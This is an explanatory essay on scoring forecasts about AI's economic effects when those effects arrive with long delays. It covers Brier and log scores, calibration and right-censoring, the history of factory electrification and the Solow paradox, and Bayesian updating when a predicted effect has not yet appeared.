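# Scoring predictions about AI's impact when the effects arrive at different speeds

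## What does it take to score a forecast, and what changes when the effect comes late?

Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what later happened and measuring how good it was with a number. Meteorologists developed the basic tools from 1950 onwards, and economists, psychologists and organisers of forecasting tournaments later adopted them. The tools work best when outcomes arrive quickly and often, as they do in rain forecasting. Predictions about AI's impact are awkward to score because some come due within months and others only after decades.

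Forecasts about AI differ widely in how long they take to score. In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress, asked 421 people what score the best AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Their median answer was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists about the growth of US total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy turns labour and capital into output. The median economist expected 1.2% a year over the five years to 2030 and 1.5% a year over the five years to 2050, compared with 0.97% in 2025. Nobody can check the 2050 forecast until the middle of the century.

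### What a forecast must contain

A forecast can be scored only if it has a defined event or quantity, a date, a probability and a resolution rule, which determines when and how the forecast is settled as having come true or not. For example, the title of a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, gives a quantity, a threshold and a date. On that question, 293 people gave probabilities, and it resolved No.

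Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a grant-maker's search for old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, found that they were often worded too imprecisely to judge their accuracy. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no accuracy level that would count as "reliable". Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to check without good data. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and older at about 232 million by 2000, but researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted people from 15. Most of these old forecasts also came without a probability, so we can't tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time had been 50% sure or 90% sure.

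Resolution rules for AI forecasts can fail within a year. The AI Digest survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, but OpenAI dropped the category and the question went unresolved. Epoch AI had to raise the final score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, which doubled the error of the median forecast of 60%. Fortune (2026) reports that US labour productivity, or output per unit of labour, has grown solidly in recent years while total factor productivity has struggled to grow. A forecast that "productivity" will rise could therefore be true by one measure and false by the other.

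Karger and colleagues avoided that problem by naming the series, but for total factor productivity they asked only for a median, the figure that the outcome has an even chance of exceeding. In 2050 we will be able to measure how far off each economist was, but not whether their uncertainty was appropriate. For GDP growth they also collected 10th and 90th percentiles, which will allow a fuller test.

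### The Brier score, the log score and honesty

Write *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (*p* − *y*)². The log score, which goes back to I. J. Good in 1952, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Suppose a forecaster puts 70% on an event:

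- If it happens, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the log score is −ln 0.7 = 0.36.
- If it does not happen, the Brier score is 0.7² = 0.49 and the log score is −ln 0.3 = 1.20.

(Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every Brier score on a yes-or-no question.)

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Not every scoring rule has this property. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who earns a reward equal to the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. She believes in a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports those probabilities, her expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, it is 0.70, so she does better by exaggerating.

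The Brier score removes that temptation. Take a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely, and work out the penalty they should expect from different public statements:

- Saying 70%: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21
- Saying 90%: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25
- Saying 100%: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30
- Saying 50%: 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25

In general, if the true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The squared term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The expected score is then *q*(1 − *q*), the minimum that *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, gives in its proof of the same result. This minimum reflects the uncertainty of the event. The expected log score is also lowest when *p* equals *q*. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.61, a forecast of 90% has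 0.76, and a forecast of 100% has an infinite one, because the log penalty is infinite when an outcome that was given zero probability occurs.

The main practical difference between the Brier score and the log score is that the log score penalizes a confident miss much more heavily. Neyman recommends the log score where it matters whether a forecaster said "very unlikely" or "almost impossible". The choice of rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose nine of ten events happen, and one forecaster said 99% every time while another said 70%. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.130, but the worse average log score, 0.470 against 0.441, because the log score penalizes the single miss at 99% so heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently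 however much data there is, so it matters to pick the rule before the results are in. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many settled forecasts, because a single outcome can't confirm or refute a 70% forecast.

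Calibration is only part of accuracy. Someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts aren't useful. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) sets out the classic split of the average Brier score into a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that probability. The refinement score is the average squared gap between that frequency and the individual outcomes, and it is low when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Meteorologists often use a three-part version, as in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026). One part is confusingly called "resolution", a statistical quantity unrelated to settling a question.

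Slow outcomes leave little data for measuring calibration. The 69 economists' forecasts will all be scored against the same productivity figure in 2030 and the same one in 2050, so their answers amount to two tests of a shared view of the economy, not 138 independent ones.

### From a capability to a statistic

Karger and colleagues observe that forecasting AI's economic effects always means forecasting both what AI systems will be able to do and how far they will spread through the economy. The spread happens in steps, and each step adds a delay. The delays below are rough orders of magnitude. The long ones are based on earlier technologies, and AI may well be faster.

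| Link | Rough wait after the previous link | Forecasts that settle here |
|---|---|---|
| A developer shows a capability | Days to months after training | Benchmark scores; whether AI can produce a convincing fake |
| A company sells a product | Weeks to a year | Revenue and user numbers |
| Firms adopt it | One to ten years | Share of firms using AI; hiring in the most exposed jobs; compliance with a law |
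| Firms reorganise work around it | Five to thirty years | Shifts between occupations; whether a law changed what firms do |
| Official statistics register the change | Months to publish, several years to tell a trend from noise | Productivity, labour force participation |

Forecasts about the early links in the chain can be scored quickly. The AI Digest survey also asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecasters had been almost exactly right about FrontierMath, but within a year they knew that their forecast for revenue, the next link, was too low by nearly half.

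On average, the economists gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet their median growth forecasts stayed close to the historical trend. These answers are compatible if the economic effects are delayed. The economists' most common explanation was slow and uneven spread. They pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to produce a measurable gain in productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, adds that power plants and data centres take years to build and that businesses need time to integrate new tools. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run concerned what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it concerned how soon such AI would arrive, so capability benchmarks will not settle the dispute.

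Even the final link is slow, although the figures come out every quarter. Researchers at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said in Fortune that a period of high growth is "usually only obvious with the benefit of some hindsight".

Jobs, policy and information each span several links. Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations can change within a few years, while overall labour force participation may take decades to show an effect. A forecast that a legislature will pass an AI law can be scored on the day of the vote, but one that the law will reduce some harm has to wait until firms have changed their conduct and someone has measured the result. In information, whether a model can imitate a politician's voice belongs in the first row. Finding out whether people come to trust the news less takes repeated surveys over many years, and the surveys will also reflect much besides AI.

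### Two opposite errors

The *lag* is the time between a cause, such as a new capability or a law, and its measurable effect. The *horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date set for settling it. The forecaster chooses only the horizon, and if it is shorter than the lag, a forecast of the effect fails even though the effect will come later.

If a predicted effect has not happened by the time of scoring, we know only that it will happen later, if at all. Statisticians call this *right-censoring*. The term comes from survival studies, in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. A researcher would get the wrong answer by recording those patients as having died on the last day or by assuming they will live forever.

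*Premature falsification* is declaring a forecast wrong before the time by which the forecaster gave its effect a substantial probability. Recent productivity data could lead people to make this mistake. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*, US total factor productivity has grown by an average of 1.11% a year since the release of ChatGPT, below the historical average of 1.23%, and by only 0.32% over the four quarters to the end of 2025. These figures are evidence against forecasts of a boom by 2025, but they provide very little evidence about the economists' forecast of 1.5% for the late 2040s.

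*Indefinite deferral* means protecting a forecast from failure by moving its date whenever the date passes. Suppose someone gives a productivity boom a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2045. If no boom has arrived by 2030, it is too early to call the forecast wrong, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance. If 2045 also passes without a boom and the forecaster now says 2060, the 60% still counts against the original forecast, and the 2060 date is a new forecast.

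The critic rejects a forecast whose effect is still on its way, and the deferrer makes the opposite error of waiting for an effect that won't come. Advice to be stricter or more patient therefore reduces one error but worsens the other. Forecasters can guard against both by writing down, at the start, the probability that the effect will appear by a given date. Statisticians have scoring rules that remain proper when the event has not yet happened.

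### Direction, size and date

A prediction such as "AI will transform productivity within ten years" makes claims about whether an effect will come, how large it will be, and when. People who agree on one of these may disagree widely on the others. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add between 0.93% and 1.16% to US GDP in total over ten years with modest investment, while Goldman Sachs has estimated a 7% gain in global GDP over ten years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) builds growth scenarios from both. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) adapts Acemoglu's method and arrives at about 20% productivity growth over a decade. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9%) by the average productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and by labour's share of costs (57%). Acemoglu's own figure for the gain per task was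 27%, which would give about 3% in the same calculation. Most of the gap between his estimate and the 20% one therefore comes from a single assumption, the average gain per task. A judge who checked in ten years only whether AI had raised output might well score all three forecasts as correct.

Some forecasters commit themselves only on the direction of an effect. Four economists writing for the Federal Reserve concluded that generative AI would most likely make a "noteworthy contribution" to labour productivity, Fortune (2025) reports, but saw a wide range of possibilities for both the amount and the speed. That may be an honest account of what they know, but it is very hard to score, because a claim about direction alone has no date by which it can fail. When forecasters defer a prediction whose date has passed, they often fall back on having said that the effect would come.

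If forecasters give separate probabilities for an effect's direction, size and timing, readers can see when they retreat from the full prediction to the direction alone. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that AI will eventually raise productivity growth. If it does, they think there is a 40% chance that the rise reaches half a percentage point a year and, if it is that large, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2035. The probability of all three is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18. If 2035 passes without such a rise, a forecaster who gave the full prediction 18% gets a Brier score of 0.03 (lower is better). A forecaster with the same beliefs who gave it 90%, their confidence in the direction alone, gets 0.81.

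## What did electrification show about judging a technology early?

Economists who expect AI's gains to come late often cite electricity, as many did in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, made the comparison famous in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). (A dynamo is an electric generator.) He argued that American factories had access to electric power for about forty years before it did much for their productivity, so in 1990 it was too early to give up on the computer. He could draw on the factory history in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), in which the energy analyst Warren Devine used engineers' reports and trade journals to piece together how manufacturers moved from steam to electricity.

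The history of electrification is good evidence that a technology can have a large effect decades after its invention, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular technology with no visible effect yet will do the same.

### Forty years from power station to productivity

Thomas Edison's companies opened the first central generating stations, in New York and London, in about 1881, and electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. The table shows what followed in US manufacturing. The motor shares come from Devine and from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). The other two columns are indexes (1879 = 100) that Devine took from the economist John Kendrick.

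| Year | Electric motors' share of factory driving power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Manufacturing output per hour rose by 14% between 1899 and 1909, by 12% in the next decade and by 72% in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital fell for forty years and then rose by half in ten years. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by under 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Its growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished growth that rises everywhere at once, like yeast, from growth that pops up here and there, like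 mushrooms. Growth in the 1920s was of the first kind, which suggests a cause common to almost all of manufacturing.

Manufacturers had been installing motors rapidly long before that. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, a table in the *Historical Statistics of the United States*, gives the capacity of electric motors in factories as 15,000 horsepower in 1889, 494,000 in 1899 and 4.6 million in 1909. Capacity grew about 300-fold in twenty years, but output per hour, had anyone been able to measure it then, would have shown no change in its rate of growth.

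### Why the gains took so long

A steam-powered factory usually had one engine. It turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

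The first manufacturers to electrify replaced only the engine. In 1895, at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through old-style shafts and belts. Owners saved some energy this way, but Devine put fuel at only 0.5% to 3% of the total cost of making a product. The better arrangement that came next typically cut coal use by 20–25%, which lowered total costs by less than 1%.

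That better arrangement was *group drive*, with several motors that each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. By 1892 General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could now stop one department without stopping the rest, and could bring related operations together in one shop. Group drive remained a major system through the First World War.

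With *unit drive*, each machine had its own motor, so factories no longer needed the shafts. Manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the belts had been, and extend a building without rehanging shafts. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so companies could put up lighter, single-storey factories through which materials moved faster and with fewer interruptions. These changes mattered far more than the savings on coal. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric driving often raised a factory's output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

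Engineers therefore knew about the large gains some twenty years before they appeared in the national figures. Several things held manufacturers back. Each motor had to handle the peak load of its own machine, so unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. Toolmakers still designed most machines for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to individual motors. Cheap power from utilities also came late. According to David, the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920. Few people knew how to design the new kind of factory, and architects and engineers had to work out the details industry by industry and place by place (David 1990, quoted in Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

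David attributed most of the delay to old factories that still worked and were not worth replacing. An owner who has already paid for a plant compares its *running* cost with the *full* cost of a new one. Suppose the steam-driven plant makes a product for $90 in wages, fuel and materials, and an electric one could make it for $75, plus $20 to pay for the new building and machines, or $95 in total. The owner is right to wait, even though the electric plant is the better technology. A company building its first factory has no old plant to keep using, so it goes electric. The new methods therefore spread largely as fast as firms built new factories, and firms built a great deal in the 1920s. A few plants kept using a motor to turn the old line shafts until the 1960s.

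### Solow's remark and the computer

In July 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for some thirty years, yet productivity growth had slowed. By David's figures, US output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996. Economists called this the *Solow paradox* or productivity paradox, and some concluded that enthusiasts had oversold the computer.

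David answered that an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from Edison's lamp (1879) and the first power stations (1881) as readers in 1990 were from Intel's memory chip (1969) and microprocessor (1970). In 1900, about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, David imagined people of that time complaining that they could see dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

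The next decade seemed to support his view. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, used estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of how much computing and communications equipment added to US growth. The contribution was 0.69 percentage points a year in 1974–90, 0.79 in 1991–95 and 1.86 in 1996–2000.

The boom faded from about 2004, when US output per hour began growing at roughly half the rate of the previous eight or nine years. Growth stayed slow for most of the 2010s. The factory surge of the 1920s, by contrast, began an era of high growth that, by David and Wright's account, lasted into the 1970s. In 1990, someone citing the dynamo would have been right to forecast that computers would raise productivity growth within ten years, but wrong to forecast a lasting return to the pace of the 1950s and 1960s.

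### Were the early sceptics wrong?

Electrification offers little evidence for the common claim that today's sceptics will look foolish later, as those of 1900 do now, because few sceptics from that period are on record. Devine quoted many engineers and manufacturers of the time, and their doubts were about how to use motors, not whether electricity would matter. In the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, for all but the largest machines. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan held that electric machine tools would make no permanent advance until makers designed motor and tool for each other, and the spread of unit drive did go together with redesigned tools. As late as 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric thought it hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions.

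Electric lighting had outright doubters. Early in 1879 William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, dismissed the idea of dividing a current among many small lamps as an illusion, and Edison demonstrated such lamps before the year ended. But Preece doubted what engineers could build, and that kind of claim can be tested within months. It is much harder to find dated records of people doubting electricity's effect on productivity, partly because nobody had the figures to argue over. Kendrick did not publish the estimates that historians now rely on until 1961.

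Some enthusiasts were wrong too. G. S. Dunn, another engineer, was "perfectly confident" in 1904 that individual motors would soon drive even very small machines, but unit drive became the most common method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, found that people at first valued the electric motor less for its economics than for its promise to revive craft shops and small businesses against centralised industry. The surge of the 1920s came instead with the fast, continuous production that Henry Ford developed at his Highland Park plant.

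Since real forecasts are scarce, it helps to score invented ones. Count a "large gain" as a decade in which output per hour in US manufacturing grows by more than 3% a year, and imagine three people in 1900, each 90% sure of one of these statements:

- **"Electricity will bring no large gain within ten years."** Output per hour grew by 1.3% a year from 1899 to 1909, so this was right, with a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better). A twenty-year version would also have been right.
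- **"Electricity will bring a large gain within ten years."** This was wrong and scores 0.81.
- **"Electricity will never bring a large gain."** This was wrong and scores 0.81, but nobody could have shown it to be wrong before the 1920s, when output per hour grew by about 5.6% a year.

One person could have held the first view and also believed that electricity would transform industry by 1930, and would have been right about both. In 1910, however, the productivity figures would have fit that person's predictions and those of the person who said "never" equally well, because both had expected no gains by then. To tell them apart, a judge would have needed other evidence, such as Crocker's reports from individual factories.

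### How firm is the forty-year lag?

Crafts thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much of computers so early. The contribution of a type of equipment to growth is roughly its share of national income multiplied by the growth rate of its stock. From 1974 to 1990 the stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8% a year, but hardware earned only 1.0% of income, so it added about 0.29 percentage points a year to growth. Software, communications equipment and efficiency gains in making computers and chips brought the total to 0.69 points. By the same method, electricity added 0.56 points a year to US growth in 1899–1929, and steam added 0.26 points a year to British growth in 1830–60 and almost nothing before. So when Solow made his remark, computers were already adding about as much to growth as electricity had in a comparable phase.

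One weakness of the comparison is that US statisticians adjusted computer prices for improving quality, but nobody has done the same for electrical equipment. Crafts estimated that removing the adjustment would cut the computer's contribution by a little under 0.2 points, leaving it close to electricity's. His argument does not contradict David's account of the factories, but it changes what a judge should look for, because a technology can contribute as much as its small share of the economy allows while the national growth rate barely moves.

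Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew 5.3% a year in the 1920s, up from 0.5% in 1899–1919. Crafts cites an estimate from David and Wright's research that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year, which is half of the acceleration. David and Wright pointed to a second cause, the end of mass immigration from Europe. After 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to the general price level, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer.

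In Britain, total factor productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% in 1924–37, a much smaller jump than in the United States. Yet by the end of the 1930s British factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electric power, helped by a national grid built mostly between 1929 and 1933. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to schooling and training. The lag and the size of the gain both depended on the country, so forecasters can't assume a forty-year lag for another technology.

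Newer research questions whether the lag existed for the factories that adopted electricity. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studied US manufacturing by industry and county, and found labour productivity gains that were "rapid and long-lasting, in contrast with established narratives". More capital per worker and changes in organisation followed quickly. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) used records of individual North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926. Those that electrified raised productivity and output relative to those that did not, with mixed effects on workers.

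Electrification could bring fast gains in each factory but slow gains in the nation if few factories changed over at a time. Suppose electrifying a factory raised its output per hour by 20%, the lower of Crocker's figures. Between 1899 and 1909 motors' share of factory power rose by about 20 percentage points, which would have added 4% to national output per hour over the decade, or 0.4% a year. A gain that small is easy to miss in the statistics. In the 1920s the share rose by 25 points, which by the same calculation would have added only 5%, but output per hour actually rose by 72%. Either electrifying a factory now raised output far more than before, as unit drive and new buildings would imply, or other forces, such as more expensive labour, caused much of the surge. The newer studies weaken the idea that early adopters waited decades for a benefit, but they do not change the slow national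 figures.

Other critics attacked the comparison with computers. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 2000 that much of the productivity revival in industries that used computers came from the economic boom. Crafts thought it was too soon to tell. The later slowdown supports Gordon, but productivity growth stayed strong through the 2001 recession and for a few years afterward, which we would not expect if the revival had been purely cyclical. The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen much faster than electricity prices, so the pace of electrification was a poor guide to the pace of computing.

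David replied to Triplett by citing Sichel's estimates that the real price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year in 1987–93 and that of electric power by 7.0% a year in 1899–1948. He added that the motors that drove machinery on the factory floor gained share at 26.2% a year in 1899–1914, and that computers gained share of business equipment at 26.4% a year in 1979–97. He warned readers not to rely on these similarities, since such matches are usually coincidences. He also argued that national accounts leave out much of what firms invest in retraining and reorganisation, an idea that economists later developed as the productivity J-curve.

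In his reply, David clarified that the history of the dynamo justified saying in 1990 that it was too soon to be disappointed in computers, but not predicting that a surge must come, or when. He had called himself a "cautious optimist" but gave no date or probability, so nobody can score his optimism against the boom of the late 1990s or its end.

### The technologies that never paid off

David chose electricity knowing that it had succeeded. Crafts's other cases, steam and computing, were successes too. The label "general-purpose technology" also tends to go to successes, because economists apply it after seeing how widely an invention spread. David and Wright worried that the list of these technologies was growing too long to be believable. Anyone who looks for slow starters on such a list will always find that they eventually succeeded.

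David acknowledged that a transition to a new technology can also lead down "blind alleys" that people eventually abandon, and he recalled the promise of atomic power "too cheap to meter". Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1954 that he expected his listeners' children to have such electricity at home. Nuclear plants now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, and households are still billed for how much electricity they use.

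Supersonic passenger travel failed more completely. Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and its airlines retired it 27 years later, in 2003, with no successor. At the same age, in 1908, electricity had not changed the pace of manufacturing productivity growth either, so a defender of supersonic travel could have used David's argument. But electricity had spread much further. By 1909 electric motors supplied a quarter of American factory power and their share was still growing, while only fourteen Concordes ever entered airline service.

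To learn how often technologies that start slowly later succeed, a researcher would have to take a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the inventions that governments and engineers were promoting in 1955, and follow every invention on it. If ten had shown no economic effect after twenty years and three of those later did, the success rate for slow starters would be 30%, but a historian who counted only those three would put it at 100%.

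## How much does it count against a forecast that nothing has happened yet?

A missing effect counts against a forecast only to the extent that the forecaster said it should be visible by now. For example, by 1910, slow productivity growth counted heavily against anyone who in 1900 had promised large gains from electricity within ten years, but not against anyone who had expected them by 1930.

### The odds between two forecasts

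Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, turns this idea into a calculation. Write S(*t*) for a forecaster's *survival probability*, the probability they gave to the event not having happened by time *t*. If nothing has happened by then, the odds between forecasters A and B become:

odds of A against B now = odds of A against B at the start × S_A(*t*) ÷ S_B(*t*)

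Suppose three people forecast the same effect, such as a clear productivity boom from AI. Fast's median arrival time is 4 years, meaning an even chance that it comes within 4 years, and Slow's is 20 years. Both assume a constant yearly chance, which is 16% for Fast and 3.4% for Slow. Sceptic thinks there is a 90% chance that it will never come, and otherwise agrees with Slow.

Fast's survival probability halves every 4 years, so after 5 years it is 2^(−5/4), or 0.42. Slow's halves every 20 years, so it is 2^(−5/20), or 0.84. Sceptic's is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.84, or 0.98.

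| Years with no effect | Fast | Slow | Sceptic | Evidence for Slow over Fast | Evidence for Sceptic over Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 2 to 1 | 1.17 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 4 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 16 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 40 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 256 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |

If all three forecasts were equally plausible at the start, five years without effects would lower Fast from 33% to 19% and raise Slow to 37% and Sceptic to 44%. A few years without effects are strong evidence against fast forecasts, but they barely separate slow forecasts from sceptical ones. It would take about 69 such years for the evidence to favour Sceptic over Slow by 10 to 1.

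If the effect does arrive, its arrival favours Slow over Sceptic by 10 to 1, whatever the year, because Sceptic gave every year a tenth of the probability that Slow gave it. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives a similar example. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it takes 50 years on average to come, and until then the people who said "about 0%" have a better record than those who said 2%. By the formula above, 50 years without a catastrophe would favour a forecast of exactly 0% over one of 2% by 2.7 to 1, and the catastrophe would then refute the 0% forecast.

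Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the same reasoning to AI itself in 2012, 56 years after the Dartmouth conference that launched the field. If machine intelligence had a 10% chance of arriving each year, a wait that long would have had a probability of only 0.3%. But the wait was only about 1.3 times as likely with an expected arrival time of 2 million years as with one of 200 years, so it did almost nothing to distinguish between them.

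Forecasters who are unsure which curve is right should move their dates later as quiet years pass. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to Fast's view and Slow's, so her median is about 8 years. After five quiet years, she should give one-third of the weight to Fast's view and two-thirds to Slow's. Her median is then a further 11 years away, so she can move her date from year 8 to year 16 without being evasive. Kokotajlo (2026), who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said that his team planned to revise its timelines every quarter as evidence came in. Dated revisions let readers see how a view changes, as long as the original forecast stays on the record.

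Most people find this kind of updating hard. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students about a passenger who reaches a bus stop at 11:30 pm and is 60% sure that the bus is still running. If it is, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. If no bus has come, the chance that one will come before midnight falls to 5/9 (56%) by 11:35, 3/7 (43%) by 11:45 and 1/5 (20%) by 11:55. None of the 61 students got all the numbers right, either for this problem or for a matching one about a letter lost in a desk. Many kept the chance at 60% throughout, as if it were a fixed property of the bus system. Others subtracted the same amount for each interval, which lowers the chance too fast.

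During the same wait, the chance that the bus will arrive in the *next* five minutes rises from 10% to 20%. So as a fixed window runs out, the forecasters who set it can say, without contradicting themselves, that the event now looks less likely to happen at all but more likely to happen soon.

### What a forecast rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. He admired Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would bend starlight, because the theory would have failed if astronomers had found no bending during the 1919 eclipse. He thought that the more possible observations a theory rules out, the better it is. Astrologers, by contrast, made their prophecies so vague that nothing could contradict them.

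No evidence by any date could refute "AI will eventually transform the economy," but one clear case would refute "AI will never transform the economy." By Popper's standard, the second claim is therefore better, whether or not it is true. A forecast that uses probabilities can rule out an outcome to a greater or lesser degree. Neither Fast nor Slow completely rules out ten quiet years, but their probability is only 18% under Fast, compared with 71% under Slow.

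Popper also insisted that people should agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory. A forecaster can do this by naming the date when their survival probability drops to, say, 5%. For Fast that is after 17 years, and for Slow after 86. Sceptic's survival probability never falls below 90%, so Sceptic has no such date, but can still name an event that would prove the forecast wrong. Slow's date is too far away to be much use to a judge, so Slow should also name nearer events that would count against the forecast.

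### Blaming a side assumption

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that nobody can test a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction from it also takes assumptions about instruments, surroundings and much else. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

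The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses two planets to show that a failed prediction can come from an error in either the theory or another assumption. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, they tried the same solution and proposed a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it.

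A forecast of an AI productivity boom assumes that AI can do the work, that firms adopt it quickly and reorganise around it, and that official statistics register the gain. If no boom comes, the forecaster can blame slow adoption and keep the other assumptions. Many of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed already expected slow adoption, so it was part of their forecast. A forecaster who mentions slow adoption only after the forecast date has passed is changing the forecast.

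When a predicted boom hasn't arrived, Bayes' rule shows how much to lower confidence in each assumption behind the forecast. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that AI greatly raises output in firms that reorganise around it and, independently, 50% sure that adoption will be fast, meaning that most firms will reorganise within five years. If both are true, she puts the chance of a boom within five years at 90%, and otherwise at zero. After five years without a boom, her confidence in fast adoption should fall from 50% to 22%, but her confidence in AI's effect should fall only from 80% to 69%. Her confidence in adoption falls further because she was less sure of it to begin with. If she had started out 95% sure of fast adoption, her confidence in AI's effect should have fallen from 80% to 37%. So forecasters who want to blame slow adoption for a missing boom need to have stated their doubts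 about adoption at the start.

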